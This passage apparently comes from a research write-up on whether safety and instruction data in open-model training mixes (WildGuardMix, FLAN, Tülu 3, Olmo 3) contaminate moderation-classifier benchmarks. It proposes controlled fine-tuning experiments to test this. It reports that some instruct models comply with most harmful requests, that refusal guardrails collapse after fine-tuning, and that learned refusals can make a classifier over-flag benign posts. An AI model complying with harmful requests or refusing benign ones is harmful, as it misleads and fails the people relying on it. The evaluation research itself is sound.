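| Tülu 3 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,983 | 11.8% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 49,373 | 49,965 | 10,957 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 38,315 | 41,100 | 10,227 | 4.0% |

These mixes use a large part of WildGuardMix's 86,759 training items, but without its moderation labels. According to *Tulu 3*, the developers kept the prompts and had GPT-4o write new responses because weaker models had written the originals.

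They also removed the 1.1% of WildGuardMix prompts and 0.7% of WildJailbreak prompts that overlapped with their own safety tests. They counted a test prompt as overlapping if shared eight-token sequences covered more than half of it. This catches copies and light edits but not paraphrases, and the remaining training prompts still resemble the test prompts. Rao and colleagues built WildGuard's test set from a held-out part of the same synthetic data as most of the training set, so a checkpoint trained on the training prompts has already been trained on material very similar to the test.

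Some guard-model benchmarks also use these datasets. *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on a guard model, describes WildJailbreak as a safety-training dataset of over 262,000 prompts with responses and gives F1 scores on it. Anyone who fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct into a classifier and tested it on WildJailbreak would have to check that the test prompts weren't among the 49,965 in the SFT mix.

FLAN is a different concern because it can supply labels. It consists of existing labelled datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. One of its sources is Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 tasks that includes a category for detecting toxic language. Each example in such a task contains a post, a question about whether it is toxic, and the annotators' answer, so a model trained on it gets the same supervision as a moderation classifier. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct each use about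 90,000 FLAN prompts, and Olmo 3's base checkpoint trained on 14.8 million FLAN documents. Both use only part of FLAN, and it is unclear how many toxicity tasks that part includes. The instruction-tuned checkpoint in the WildGuard comparison probably trained on FLAN data too, since *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) lists FLAN v2 as part of the Tülu 2 mix.

The developers' clean-up wouldn't necessarily remove these tasks. Ettinger and colleagues searched the midtraining data for every benchmark in their evaluation suite and removed the matches, including more than 60,000 training examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. This search would miss a hate-speech dataset that isn't in the suite.

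### Same texts, same labels and learned refusals

Suppose the test set for a new classifier contains the post about immigrants, which human annotators have labelled "hateful". The checkpoint's earlier training data could affect the test score in several ways.

If the classifier was already trained on a test post with the same label, it may have memorized the label. It would then score higher on the test than on new posts. This is the most serious kind of overlap, and it can happen with a base checkpoint if a FLAN task in its training data covers the dataset.

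If the base checkpoint saw labeled posts from the dataset but not the test posts, the classifier's test score is still valid. The classifier has learned how these annotators apply the labels and should do equally well on new posts from the same source. But it learned part of this before fine-tuning, so the new labels account for only part of its performance.

Seeing the post without a label should help much less. A web crawl may well contain the original thread, and the replies may hint that people found the post hateful, but they don't include the annotators' labels. Dialogues built from a safety dataset can reveal more. If GPT-4o declined the harmful requests in WildGuardMix and answered the harmless ones, its responses reveal most of the label. A checkpoint trained on these dialogues has learned something close to a "harmful" or "harmless" label for each prompt. This could inflate a guard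 model's score on the same prompts almost as much as training on the labels would.

Learning to refuse other requests can't teach a model the answer to a test item, so any improvement it brings on new texts is real, although it comes from alignment and not from the labels. It could also lower the score, for instance by making the classifier too ready to flag a post like "My landlord called us vermin".

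Even an exact copy of a test question in the training data doesn't always raise the score. Ettinger and colleagues compared midtraining with and without the contaminated documents. Removing them substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including DROP, but raised the score on GSM8K, which had leaked completely. Developers of another model had seen the same thing and thought it happened because the leaked questions were formatted differently from the test. Researchers should therefore measure the effect of an overlap instead of assuming it, for example by scoring the test items that appear in the training data separately from the rest.

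### Closed training recipes

This check requires the training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data consists of 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, midtraining and post-training. Researchers could use a similar index to search for every post in a hate-speech test set and identify the training stage of any matches.

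Nobody outside the companies can check whether the base Llama, Gemma and Mistral models had instruction or safety training, because their full training data are not public. Yin and colleagues got almost the same scores from the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but we can't tell from such a near-tie whether alignment contributed nothing useful or the base checkpoint already had some of the same training.

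Closed recipes also make it unclear how much safety alignment an instruct checkpoint has had. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how to reduce unnecessary refusals, reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. The researchers couldn't explain why instruct models differed in compliance because the alignment data were secret, so they used base models for their main experiments. Olmo 3's base checkpoint refused more than half of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The two tests used different requests, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a base checkpoint from one developer may well refuse more than an instruct checkpoint from another.

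The comparison isn't possible for some models. Microsoft released only the chat-trained version of Phi-4, so researchers have no base version to start from.

### Adding a known amount of safety training

Researchers can avoid the secrecy by doing the alignment themselves. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) examines why later fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. The researchers trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a general instruction dataset. They mixed in different numbers of safety examples, which paired harmful prompts from BeaverTails with responses from Meta's chat model. The table shows the results before any further fine-tuning. For the two middle amounts, it gives the version with randomly chosen safety examples.

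| Safety examples | Harmfulness score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.33% | 6.93 |
| 1,000 | 21.67% | 7.03 |
| 5,000 | 6.67% | 7.28 |
| About 7,700 | 3.33% | 6.68 |

The amount of safety data had a large effect on harmfulness but little effect on general usefulness. The four models therefore differ mainly in safety alignment, while a base checkpoint and a company's chat model also differ substantially in other ways.

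Hsiung and colleagues didn't train moderation classifiers, but their design would suit this question. A researcher could fine-tune the base checkpoint and all four aligned versions on the same moderation labels, with five random seeds each, for 25 runs. The difference between the base checkpoint and the version with no safety examples would show the effect of instruction tuning. The differences among the four aligned versions would show the effect of safety alignment and whether it grows with the number of safety examples. AUC would show whether alignment changes how well the classifier ranks posts, and false alarms at a fixed cut-off would show whether it only makes the classifier stricter.

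The same design could separate the effects of texts, labels and refusals. One version would train on the 7,700 harmful prompts with refusals, another on the same prompts followed by the word "unsafe", and a third on the prompts alone. Each would need the same number of harmless prompts, paired with answers, "safe" labels or no response, respectively, because a model trained only on harmful prompts could learn to give one reply to everything. If the version with refusals did as well on the moderation test as the version with labels, the refusals would be serving as labels.

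The experiment shouldn't take its test data from BeaverTails, which is itself a moderation dataset. It should also filter any refusals out of the general instruction data, or the model trained without safety examples might still learn to refuse. *WildTeaming at Scale* removed examples containing phrases such as "I am an AI language model" from its instruction mix before adding its own safety data.

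Llama-2-7B is not a perfectly clean starting point either. According to a note in *base llms refuse too*, its base version also refuses some harmful requests, although its pretraining data end before the release of ChatGPT. Olmo 3 would allow a stricter test, because its developers released the checkpoint from before midtraining along with the midtraining data. Wang and colleagues have already repeated midtraining on a 10-billion-token version of the mix, a tenth of the full length, after replacing a single word throughout. A researcher could use the same method to remove the Tülu 3 dialogues and the FLAN tasks, then fine-tune classifiers from the edited and unedited base checkpoints. The refusals in the web text would remain, but the two checkpoints would differ only in the instruction data.
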